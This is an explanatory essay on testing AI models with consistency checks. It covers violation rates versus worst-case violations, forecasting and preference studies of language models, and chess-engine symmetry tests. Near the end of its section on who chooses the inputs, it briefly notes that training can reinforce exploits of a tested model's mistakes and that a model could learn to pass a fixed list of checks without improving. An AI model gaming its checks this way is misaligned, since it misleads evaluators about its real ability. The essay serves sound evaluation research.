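# Violation rates and worst-case violations in increasingly capable models

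## Consistency checks, and the difference between a violation rate and the existence of a violation

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. We don't need to know the correct answers, only a rule that they must obey. For example, a football team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so its chance of winning the cup cannot be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. Suppose a forecasting model, asked before the 2026 tournament, had given Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of those numbers would have been wrong, though we could not tell which from the numbers alone.

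Such tests are most useful where nobody can mark individual answers, such as the judgements of a chess engine that beats every human, forecasts for 2040, and legal rulings on which lawyers disagree. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used the tournament example to introduce a general framework, then applied the framework to all three cases. Software engineers had long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to check that a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

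A tester can draw questions at random and count how often the model fails, or search for questions on which it fails. A model that fails very rarely on random questions may still fail badly on questions that a determined tester finds.

### The general form

Write f for the model, x₁, …, xₙ for a set of related inputs, and y₁, …, yₙ for the true answers, which exist but which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule pairs two relations: whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if its own answers also obey Q, for all inputs:

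P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A failed check means that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q whenever P holds. In the tournament example, P is the fact that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the inequality y₁ ≤ y₂. Fluri and colleagues wrote many rules of this kind. A chess engine should value a position the same after White and Black swap places. The predicted 100-metre record for 2040 should not be slower than the one for 2025. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. If a model refuses a defendant bail, it should still refuse when a felony is added to the defendant's criminal record.

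Answers can break a rule by a little or a lot, so the framework also needs to measure severity. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) require only that the measure be zero exactly when Q holds. For the tournament, the natural choice is the excess of one probability over the other, which is ten percentage points here. At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be off by at least five points, because smaller corrections to both would leave them in the wrong order.

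The measured size of a violation depends on the scale. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% misses the required sum by ten points, and so does a model that gives 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues object to treating these alike. Their own measure, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts, is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a guaranteed profit exists, on the ground that a bettor can make any such profit as large as he likes by multiplying the stakes. That is true of uncapped bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total stake at one unit, which makes the size of the profit meaningful.

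Some small disagreements are harmless, so a tester needs a severity threshold above which a disagreement counts as a violation. For example, Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, tended to round its probabilities to multiples of 5%, which can by itself produce a gap of up to 0.05. They called violations "strong" only above 0.2. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at a violation as severe as giving the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning the same election.

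All of this assumes that P holds, and sometimes it doesn't. Among the example paraphrases that Fluri and colleagues print, one asks about "at least 100 deaths" in a conflict between the United States and China and another about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties can include the wounded, so a model that gave the second question a higher probability might be right. The team checked its paraphrases by hand but concedes that some unsound ones may remain. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that a tester should give the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

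### Consistent answers can be wrong

Passing a consistency check proves little, although failing one proves an error. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers to questions about stock prices will never contradict each other. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything also passes several checks, including those on paraphrases and opposites. That forecaster fails others, such as the check that the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

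More checks leave less room for lazy answers of this kind, but even a complete set of checks cannot rule out bad answers. Andrews builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities leave no opening for a guaranteed profit if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Passing every possible check on a given set of events therefore shows only that some distribution fits the model's answers, and that distribution could be terrible.

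In practice, consistency and accuracy tend to go together. Across fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and forecasting error. Paleka and colleagues found more mixed results. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error, but on questions made from news articles, the correlation for violations of the rule for opposites was −0.36. Part of any such link arises because better models are better at both. When the same team made a forecaster more consistent by correcting its answers against each other, its accuracy did not reliably improve. So consistency is a useful clue to accuracy in a model that nobody has tuned for consistency, and probably a much weaker one after such tuning.

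### Separating randomness from inconsistency

A language model asked the same question twice may give a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next. These answers are strictly inconsistent, but Paleka and colleagues argue that this is no reason to discard a forecaster.

The most direct remedy is a control experiment. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo a series of questions, each in four different wordings, and about 30% of the questions produced a strong violation. When they repeated the experiment using the same wording all four times, the rate fell to 6%. They estimate that chance accounts for less than a fifth of the strong violations and that the change of wording causes the rest. They had already reduced the noise by asking each query three or six times and taking the median answer.

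Paleka and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They imagine an honest forecaster who estimates each probability from a limited number of simulated futures, and whose answers therefore scatter around the truth. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities a and b, they divide the gap by the spread that such a forecaster would show:

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))

They also add a very small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The pair 50% and 60% scores about 0.14, which they use as the threshold. The analogous score for the 48% and 50% runs is about 0.03, well below the threshold. One weakness is that the team chose the test's tolerance by hand. They did not measure how much each model's answers scatter, and left that to later work.

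Andrews and Sarkar checked how much answers varied between runs for one model, OpenAI's openly downloadable GPT-OSS-120B. It gave the same answer on all five passes 95% of the time, and averaging the five answers made its forecasts only modestly more coherent, so its contradictions were stable. Fluri and colleagues would count even random contradictions against a model in high-stakes use, which seems fair. For counting violations, though, it helps to fix one answer per question, such as the median of several runs, so that each set of questions has a single severity.

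### Four quantities

Let x be a set of related questions, such as the pair about Argentina, and let X be all the sets that anyone may put to the model. Let s(x) be the severity of the disagreement on x, and let t be the severity threshold. A tester draws at random from the test distribution D, which could be positions from master games or questions from a forecasting site.

| Quantity | In symbols | In words |
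|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | r = Pr[s(x) > t], with x drawn from D | How often a random draw gives a violation |
| Existence | s(x) > t for some x in X | Whether there is any violation at all, however rare |
| Largest severity | M = sup s(x) over all x in X | How bad a violation can get |
| Search success | π(A, B) = Pr[method A finds an x with s(x) > t within budget B] | The chance that a given search finds a violation before its queries run out |

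If D yields only permitted inputs, a positive violation rate implies that a violation exists. A positive probability that the search succeeds also implies that one exists. A violation exists exactly when M > t.

The reverse inferences mostly fail. A violation can exist while the rate is zero if D never produces the inputs that cause it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for classifiers whose inputs undergo small changes. It distinguishes the supremum of the loss, which covers every permitted change, from the essential supremum, which ignores any set of changes with probability zero and is therefore equal or smaller. It also defines a family of measures between the average and the extreme. For a tolerance ρ, the measure is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability no greater than ρ. This level rises as ρ shrinks, but never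 passes the true supremum. A table of violation rates at rising thresholds traces the same kind of curve, but a sample does not reach the far end, where the rarest and worst cases are.

The rate also doesn't limit how severe violations can be. At one violation per thousand draws, the disagreements could all barely exceed the threshold, or they could be as large as the scale permits. If the set of permitted inputs X grows, M can rise or stay the same but never fall, whereas a rate measured on a correspondingly wider distribution can rise or fall. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure likewise never decreases as they add events to the set they query.

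The violation rate r determines a search's chance of success only when the search samples at random. The chance of finding a violation in B independent draws is 1 − (1 − r)^B, so with a rate of one in a million and a million draws it is about 63%. A directed search uses the model's earlier answers or internal workings to choose what to try next, and no formula gives its chance of success from r. It may quickly find a violation that D would never produce. It may also get stuck in an unpromising region and do worse than random sampling, so a failed search is evidence about the search as well as the model.

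### Why existence alone settles little

It is sensible to presume that any model that gives informative answers and makes some mistakes has violations. To have none, its answers must be consistent across every permitted set of questions, and for a language model that includes every wording of every question. Local repairs do not achieve this consistency. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each answer with the answer to its own paraphrase moves the first two to roughly 0.55 and 0.65, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

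This presumption has exceptions. The machine that always answers 50% never contradicts itself over a paraphrase, and even a fallible model may have no violations if the threshold for counting them is high enough. One counterexample establishes inconsistency, as Fluri and colleagues observe, but proving consistency is hard for most properties. For one common kind, stability under small adversarial changes to the input, it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) add that a verdict of "not verifiable" doesn't show how robust a network is, and they estimate the proportion of violating inputs instead. Researchers can also measure how severe the violations get and how much effort it takes to find one.

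### What a clean sample allows

Suppose a tester draws 400,000 sets of questions at random and finds no violation. Fluri and colleagues ran several of their chess checks on a sample this large, using positions from master games, and one check gave a rate of 0% at their higher thresholds. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of finding no violation is (1 − r)^400,000. This chance is 5% when r ≈ 3/400,000, or 7.5 per million. At any higher rate, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

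Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce zero events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, which here is 11.5 per million. The rule is standard in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may have a side effect that no trial patient suffered.

A limit of 7.5 violations per million uses allows 7,500 violations in a billion uses. This is the upper limit at that confidence level. The true figure may be zero, but the tester can't tell from this sample. Lowering the limit to one expected violation per billion uses would take three billion tests without a violation. The severity of the worst violation users should expect also grows with the number of uses, but this requires a separate calculation.

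The rule requires independent draws, so ten positions from one game provide less evidence than ten positions from ten games. The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, so 400,000 clean results guarantee nothing about inputs outside it. *Missing data as data* notes that a count of zero becomes much stronger evidence of absence when the sample covers nearly the whole population, as when 99% of a city's residents report no burglary. No sample comes near covering the possible chess positions, let alone the questions that people can ask.

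### Who chooses the inputs

Which of the four quantities matters depends on who picks the questions. With ordinary users, it is the violation rate. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) defend a probabilistic standard. They argue that real-world inputs come from distributions that nobody designed to cause failure, and that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to meet. This argument holds as long as the test distribution resembles actual use, and small departures can matter. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, to imitate unconnected users, and found that an irrelevant detail in the request could raise incoherence by an order of magnitude. One of the most damaging details was a remark of a kind real users often make, that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Where a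 single bad failure would do serious harm, the relevant measure is the rate of violations above a high severity threshold.

Testers hunting for faults want a method that finds violations efficiently. When it finds none, they should report the method and the search budget along with the result, because the meaning of "no violations found" depends on both.

An attacker needs only one violation, chooses it deliberately and can often reuse it, so it hardly matters how rarely ordinary users would encounter it. The relevant quantities are the severity of the worst violation and the budget at which some available method becomes likely to succeed. The defender also has to allow for attackers with better methods than its own. A public chatbot serves both ordinary users and attackers, so its developer needs the violation rate as well as these worst-case measures.

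The hardest case is another model trained against the one under test, such as a game-playing program that learns only to beat one particular engine, or a model whose training rewards come from the tested model's judgements. Training then works as a directed search as large as the whole training run, and it reinforces whatever exploits the tested model's mistakes, even if nobody intends this. For such a pairing, largest severity is a safer guide than a low violation rate on ordinary inputs. Paleka and colleagues suggest using the same pressure to improve a forecaster during training, with an adversarial agent that builds new checks the forecaster is likely to fail. A fixed list of checks would be easier to run, but a model could learn to pass it without getting better at forecasting.

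## Random sampling of language models: how violation rates change with capability

Most studies of consistency in language models give several models the same questions, chosen without regard to how any model will answer, and compare the violation rates. Stronger models usually have lower rates, but the improvement is large for some rules and barely detectable for others, and on a few rules stronger models do worse.

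### GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues put 380 sets of forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and to the stronger GPT-4. They used four rules, including those for opposites and paraphrases. The third is that a quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, must not fall from one forecast year to the next. The fourth is Bayes' rule, P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A), which holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. These are the shares of sets with a strong violation, meaning a severity above 0.2:

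| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Strong violations on opposites fell from 92 pairs to 19. On Bayes' rule they fell from 35 sets to 30, but with only 51 sets, a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

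The rows aren't directly comparable because severity is defined differently for each. For opposites, a strong violation is a gap of more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the team defined severity as the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. For example, products of 0.30 and 0.25 count as a strong violation. This stricter standard partly explains why the Bayes figures are so high, but not why they hardly changed. The average severity, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.34 to 0.10 on opposites but only from 0.28 to 0.25 on Bayes' rule.

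Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may keep exposing failures even if models improve drastically. This seems plausible because a model can give consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite by working out one and subtracting it from 1, whereas Bayes' rule requires four separate answers to be consistent with each other.

### Ten rules measured in one unit

In the next large comparison, Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on ten rules, with 500 sets of questions per rule for most models. They expressed every violation as arbitrage profit, which avoided the problem of different scales.

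To calculate the profit, they treat the model's probabilities as prices that a bettor can change. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The bettor looks for the new prices that make the smallest possible gain as large as it can be. For an event at 50% and its opposite at 60%, the best response is to move the prices to about 45% and 55%, which earns the 0.010 mentioned earlier whether or not the event happens. For an event and its opposite with stated probabilities a and b, the general formula is:

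profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The same procedure works for all the other rules, including one that links three events through a chain of conditional probabilities.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which the team ranked among the best reasoning models of the time, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the pairs of opposites built from forecasting-site questions, 56% of the paraphrases and 41% of the sets that tested conditional probabilities. GPT-4's rates a year earlier were far lower, but that study used different questions and a much higher threshold (a total of more than 120% for an event and its opposite, instead of 110%), so the two studies do not form a single trend.

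Consistency and accuracy were also linked when the team averaged inconsistency over all ten rules. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The correlation between their statistical measure of inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.85 on forecasting-site questions and 0.66 on questions made from news articles. The error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, had correlations with the Brier score of only 0.55 and 0.38, so for this group of models, consistency was a better guide to forecasting skill than a general exam was.

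This result has limits, because the group was small and a model's Brier score depends partly on how recent its training data is. Violations of some rules were also almost useless for predicting the Brier score. For the rule that P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and B), the correlation was at most 0.25. The team sensibly left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% to everything, because including them would have inflated the correlations.

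### Cycles in preferences

Preferences can conflict even though they have no correct answers. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A cannot be following a single ranking. The three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between described outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair they used in both orders and pooled the answers, then drew triples of outcomes at random and counted cycles. The share of cycles fell steeply as MMLU scores rose and was below 1% for the largest models.

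A violation rate of 1% is much better than 25%, but it still allows many cycles. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so 1% would be roughly 207,000 cycles.

These choices were hypothetical, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out what they chose. Each model saw two questions at a time, picked one and had to answer it. Most of the 200 questions came from Quora, and the pairings gave 2,400 triples per model. The team measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the models scored between 12 and 57. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, so more capable models again tended to have fewer cycles.

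Part of this trend comes from position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Because the team randomised the order of the options, a model that always picked the first one would be choosing at random, and about a quarter of its triples would be cycles. The team removed the six models that would pick their favoured position at least 76% of the time when they otherwise had no preference between the options. Four of these were among the six least capable models in the study. Among the remaining 14 models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

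The team also ran the experiment with professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. After they removed the biased models, the correlation was only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 13 (p = 0.42).

Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Those results are the right ones for estimating how often a user will get contradictory choices, but the filtered results, which are weak, are more relevant to whether stronger models have better-ordered preferences. The steep decline that Mazeika and colleagues found is some evidence that position bias doesn't explain the whole trend, since pooling both orders should cancel much of that bias.

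Randomness may also help explain why more capable models had fewer cycles. Wang and colleagues ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, so a model that is nearly indifferent between two questions chooses almost at random. More capable models had stronger preferences (r = 0.51), so they made fewer of these near-random choices. That alone would have given them fewer cycles, but we can't tell from the experiment how many fewer.

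### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) does separate the two. Potash tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

In one example, the model reads reports about whether a fictional textile plant will close. Every news source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which kind a certain newspaper is from its past record. The correct probabilities satisfy:

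P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

0.307 = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374

Potash asks for each of the five probabilities in a separate session, so the model can't see its other answers. He then compares the direct answer with the figure that the other four answers imply. The difference between them, in log-odds, is the residual:

r = logit(direct answer) − logit(implied answer), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

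If a model got the four parts right but answered 35% when asked directly, the residual would be about 0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds give more weight to changes in small probabilities, so a change from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

A residual can come from real disagreement among the model's judgements or from sensitivity to wording. To tell which, Potash asked some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average to zero, and the cause is sensitivity to wording. If all three are 0.3, averaging doesn't reduce the residual, and the judgements really disagree.

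In practice most cases fall in between. He models each residual as a fixed part plus noise, and estimates the noise variance σ² from the spread across the three wordings. An average over three wordings still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so he subtracts this amount:

persistent residual = √(mean of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is the average residual over the three wordings of one question, and the mean is over all questions. If the subtraction gives a negative number, he sets it to zero.

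The table gives his results in log-odds. The last column is the violation rate with a severity threshold of 0.5, which is about 12 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Residuals above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 2 of 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 4 of 130 |
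| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16 of 130 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 20 of 130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 25 of 130 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 26 of 130 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 32 of 130 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did very well, with direct answers that differed on average by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points from the figures their other answers implied. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual, but GLM's disagreements mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the disagreement. More of Gemini's remained under every wording. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had clear persistent disagreements, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a small but detectable one.

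The averages depend heavily on the mix of questions. When the records stated every number and the task was a plain calculation, no model's average residual was above 0.055. The hardest questions described the evidence only in words and asked about claims with several linked parts. The average residual on these was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus and 0.80 for Haiku.

Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used 400 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Within a model, the residual was also no smaller when one wording of a question happened to produce more reasoning than another.

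The study offers suggestive evidence about capability, but the models come from six developers and ran at different effort settings, and Potash didn't place them on a common scale of capability. In the cleanest comparison, between two Anthropic models, the small, fast Haiku had eight times as many residuals above 0.5 as Opus. The intervals for persistent disagreement are wide because the estimates rest on only 57 items.

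### Rules that larger models break more often

Some results show the opposite trend. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve pre-trained models from three families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word of a text, so the team examined those predictions instead of asking the models questions. After the words "A Golden Retriever is a", a model that accepts "dog" as the next word should also accept "mammal".

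A raw prediction can't be read as the probability that a word is acceptable, because many acceptable words compete for the same place. The team therefore adjusted each prediction for the number of plausible alternatives. If the adjusted probabilities for "dog" and "mammal" are p₁ and p₂, the score for the rule "if dog, then mammal" is:

1 − p₁(1 − p₂)

The team counted an example as a pass only if the score was above 0.75, the score of a model with both probabilities at 0.5.

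In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate on such implications fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. On a longer rule, which added the premise that every dog is a mammal, it fell from 81.0% to 40.4%. Pass rates on both rules also declined with size in Meta's Llama 3 family and, a little less regularly, in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On negation, where a word should be acceptable after either "is" or "is not" but not both, each of the twelve models passed between 16% and 23% of examples, with no clear effect of size.

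Larger models do worse on implications. The smallest Gemma model gave the broader word ("mammal") a probability that was on average 0.17 higher than that of the specific word ("dog"), while the largest gave it one that was 0.24 lower. One likely reason is that people more often write that a golden retriever is a dog than that it is a mammal, and a better model of text will reflect this.

The scoring also favours less accurate models. For a golden retriever, a model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "mammal" 0.7 scores 0.73 and fails. A model that gives both words 0.2 is clearly less accurate, but it scores 0.84 and passes because it gives the premise, "dog", such a low probability.

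Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the arithmetic above supports them. The disagreement still affects anyone who uses these probabilities directly. But it is weak evidence about the answers a large model gives after being trained as an assistant, and even the largest model in the study was small by current standards.

### Improvements that stay with one rule

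Attempts to make a given model more consistent often help with one rule but not others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question first and then answer both. Strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, or from 19 pairs to 5, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only five sets of questions, so it is safest to conclude that the instruction didn't help with these two rules.

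Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrected the forecasts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They replaced each forecast with the price their imaginary bettor would have moved it to. Correcting for one rule made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, and correcting for opposites and paraphrases together improved consistency on both. Consistency on other rules did not reliably improve.

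Training a model to forecast better has mixed effects too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions. They rewarded it for correct answers and for probabilities that matched its actual chance of being right. This made the model, which they named OpenForecaster-8B, much more accurate. They then tested whether its forecasts followed the ten rules from Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028.

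Average arbitrage profit fell on nine of the ten rules. It fell by 75% on the rule for the probability that two events both happen, and by 67% on the rule that an event cannot be more likely than something it implies. It rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, on the rule for opposite questions. The statistical measure also got worse on this rule, by 37%, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the change. During training, Chandak and colleagues graded each answer separately and never compared it with the answer to the opposite question. Training like this can make a model more accurate without making its answers to opposite questions more consistent.

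The overall improvement was modest. In the detailed results, arbitrage profit fell by 15% and the statistical measure by 4%. The paper's main text reports reductions of 44% and 19%, which don't match those results.

### The questions that a sample leaves out

All these studies measure typical behaviour on the questions tested, and the better recent models do well. The results are much weaker evidence of how models behave on questions chosen to cause trouble.

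Several teams deliberately excluded strange questions. When Paleka and colleagues combined two events into one question, they had a language model rate how relevant the events were to each other, and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations out of 2,000 for each rule. This was meant to exclude questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. Wang and colleagues picked their 180 Quora questions by hand and rejected any that were unclear or very specialised. These decisions were reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a hostile user would look for the kinds of questions they excluded. The choice of rules also matters. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when the events in a set had richer logical connections.

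The samples are also small. A failure that affects one question in a thousand has only a 12% chance of appearing among 130 questions.

An average can also hide failures that are easy to repeat. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the third-lowest average residual of the seven models that Potash tested, and its answers agreed almost exactly on at least half of the questions. Its errors were concentrated in a few items, which it tended to get wrong under all three wordings. Those items carry little weight in a random sample, but anyone who found one could ask it repeatedly.

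## Chess engines: random positions and searched positions compared

Chess engines are convenient for studying rare failures because a tester can make an engine stronger by changing one setting, give it hundreds of thousands of positions, and check its answers against the symmetries of the board. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues did this with two of the strongest engines in the world. For one check, they also compared random positions with positions that an evolutionary search algorithm had generated to cause violations.

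### How Leela values a position

The main engine studied was Leela Chess Zero, which is free and built on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) explains that such engines use a large neural network to estimate the result from any position and assign probabilities to the next move. These probabilities guide a search through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Each position the search examines is a node. With one node, the engine doesn't search and relies only on the network's estimate. More nodes make the engine slower and stronger.

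Leela reports an expected result q for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). It also estimates the probability d of a draw, and the chance of winning follows from the two:

P(win) = (q + 1 − d) / 2

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.25 in q means a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. A difference of 1 is the gap between a certain draw and a certain win.

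### The four checks

The team compared these evaluations rather than Leela's chosen moves, because a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch between two equally good moves.

The first check uses forced moves, where a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. Playing that move can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it. Leela scores each position from the perspective of the player to move, so the sign flips after the move, and the severity of a violation is |q(before) + q(after)|.

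The check on recommended moves does the same with the move that Leela considers best. Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the best move it has found there. The evaluations before and after that move therefore both estimate the result once it is played, and should match even if the move is bad and changes the true value of the game. A very small drift is normal because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on, and the team didn't count differences of that size.

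The mirroring check swaps White's and Black's set-ups and keeps everything else the same. The last check rotates or reflects the board. It is valid only for positions without pawns, which move in one direction, and without castling, which depends on the home squares of king and rook. Such a position has seven other versions (three rotations and four reflections), and the team recorded the largest difference in evaluation among them.

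For the first three checks, the team used 400,000 positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They chose only middlegame positions, after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board, because players have studied openings and endgames in great depth. Positions without pawns are rare in master games, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 at random, giving each side the same four pieces.

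Programmers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces and published the solutions. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) used solved endgames to study how often Leela is right and how that depends on its search budget. For positions with eight or more pieces, like those used here, a tester has no published solutions to compare against and has to check the engine's answers for consistency instead.

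### Violation rates on random positions

Each column shows the share of positions where Leela's two evaluations at 400 nodes differed by more than the stated amount.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
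| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large disagreements are much rarer than small ones. On recommended moves, the disagreement exceeded 0.05 in about one position in five, but it exceeded 0.75 in only about 40 of the 400,000 positions sampled.

Those few violations are serious, though. In the published examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the player's estimated winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate.

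A higher rate in one row doesn't necessarily mean that the check is harder. The rotated boards are artificial, and each had seven chances to produce a large difference. Mirroring probably has low rates because Leela's network receives every board from the point of view of the player to move, which makes a position and its mirror image nearly identical inputs. If so, the low rate comes from how the programmers encoded the board and is little evidence of how well Leela understands chess.

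### How the rate falls as Leela gets stronger

The team then repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of nodes. These are the shares of positions with a difference above 0.25:

| Nodes | Share above 0.25 | Roughly one position in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | 3,300 |

This is a large improvement, more than 350-fold from the first row to the last. But each further reduction takes a lot of computation. From 400 to 3,200 nodes, an eightfold increase, the number of violations fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the severity threshold. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the results lie close to a straight line, which means that the violation rate follows a power law:

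violation rate ∝ (nodes)^(−α)

A threefold fall in the violation rate for eight times as many nodes gives α = ln 3 / ln 8 ≈ 0.53, and a 6.6-fold fall gives α ≈ 0.91. Cutting the rate by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times as many nodes, so a tenfold cut takes 13 to 78 times as many, and a thousandfold cut takes about 2,000 to 480,000 times as many.

Starting from 400 nodes, a thousandfold cut would therefore need between 800,000 and 190 million nodes per position. A home computer that examines a few thousand positions a second would need minutes for the lower figure and half a day or more for the higher one. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because the calculation extrapolates a trend measured over a factor of eight to a factor of thousands. It also applies only to random positions from master games.

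### Was Leela superhuman in these tests?

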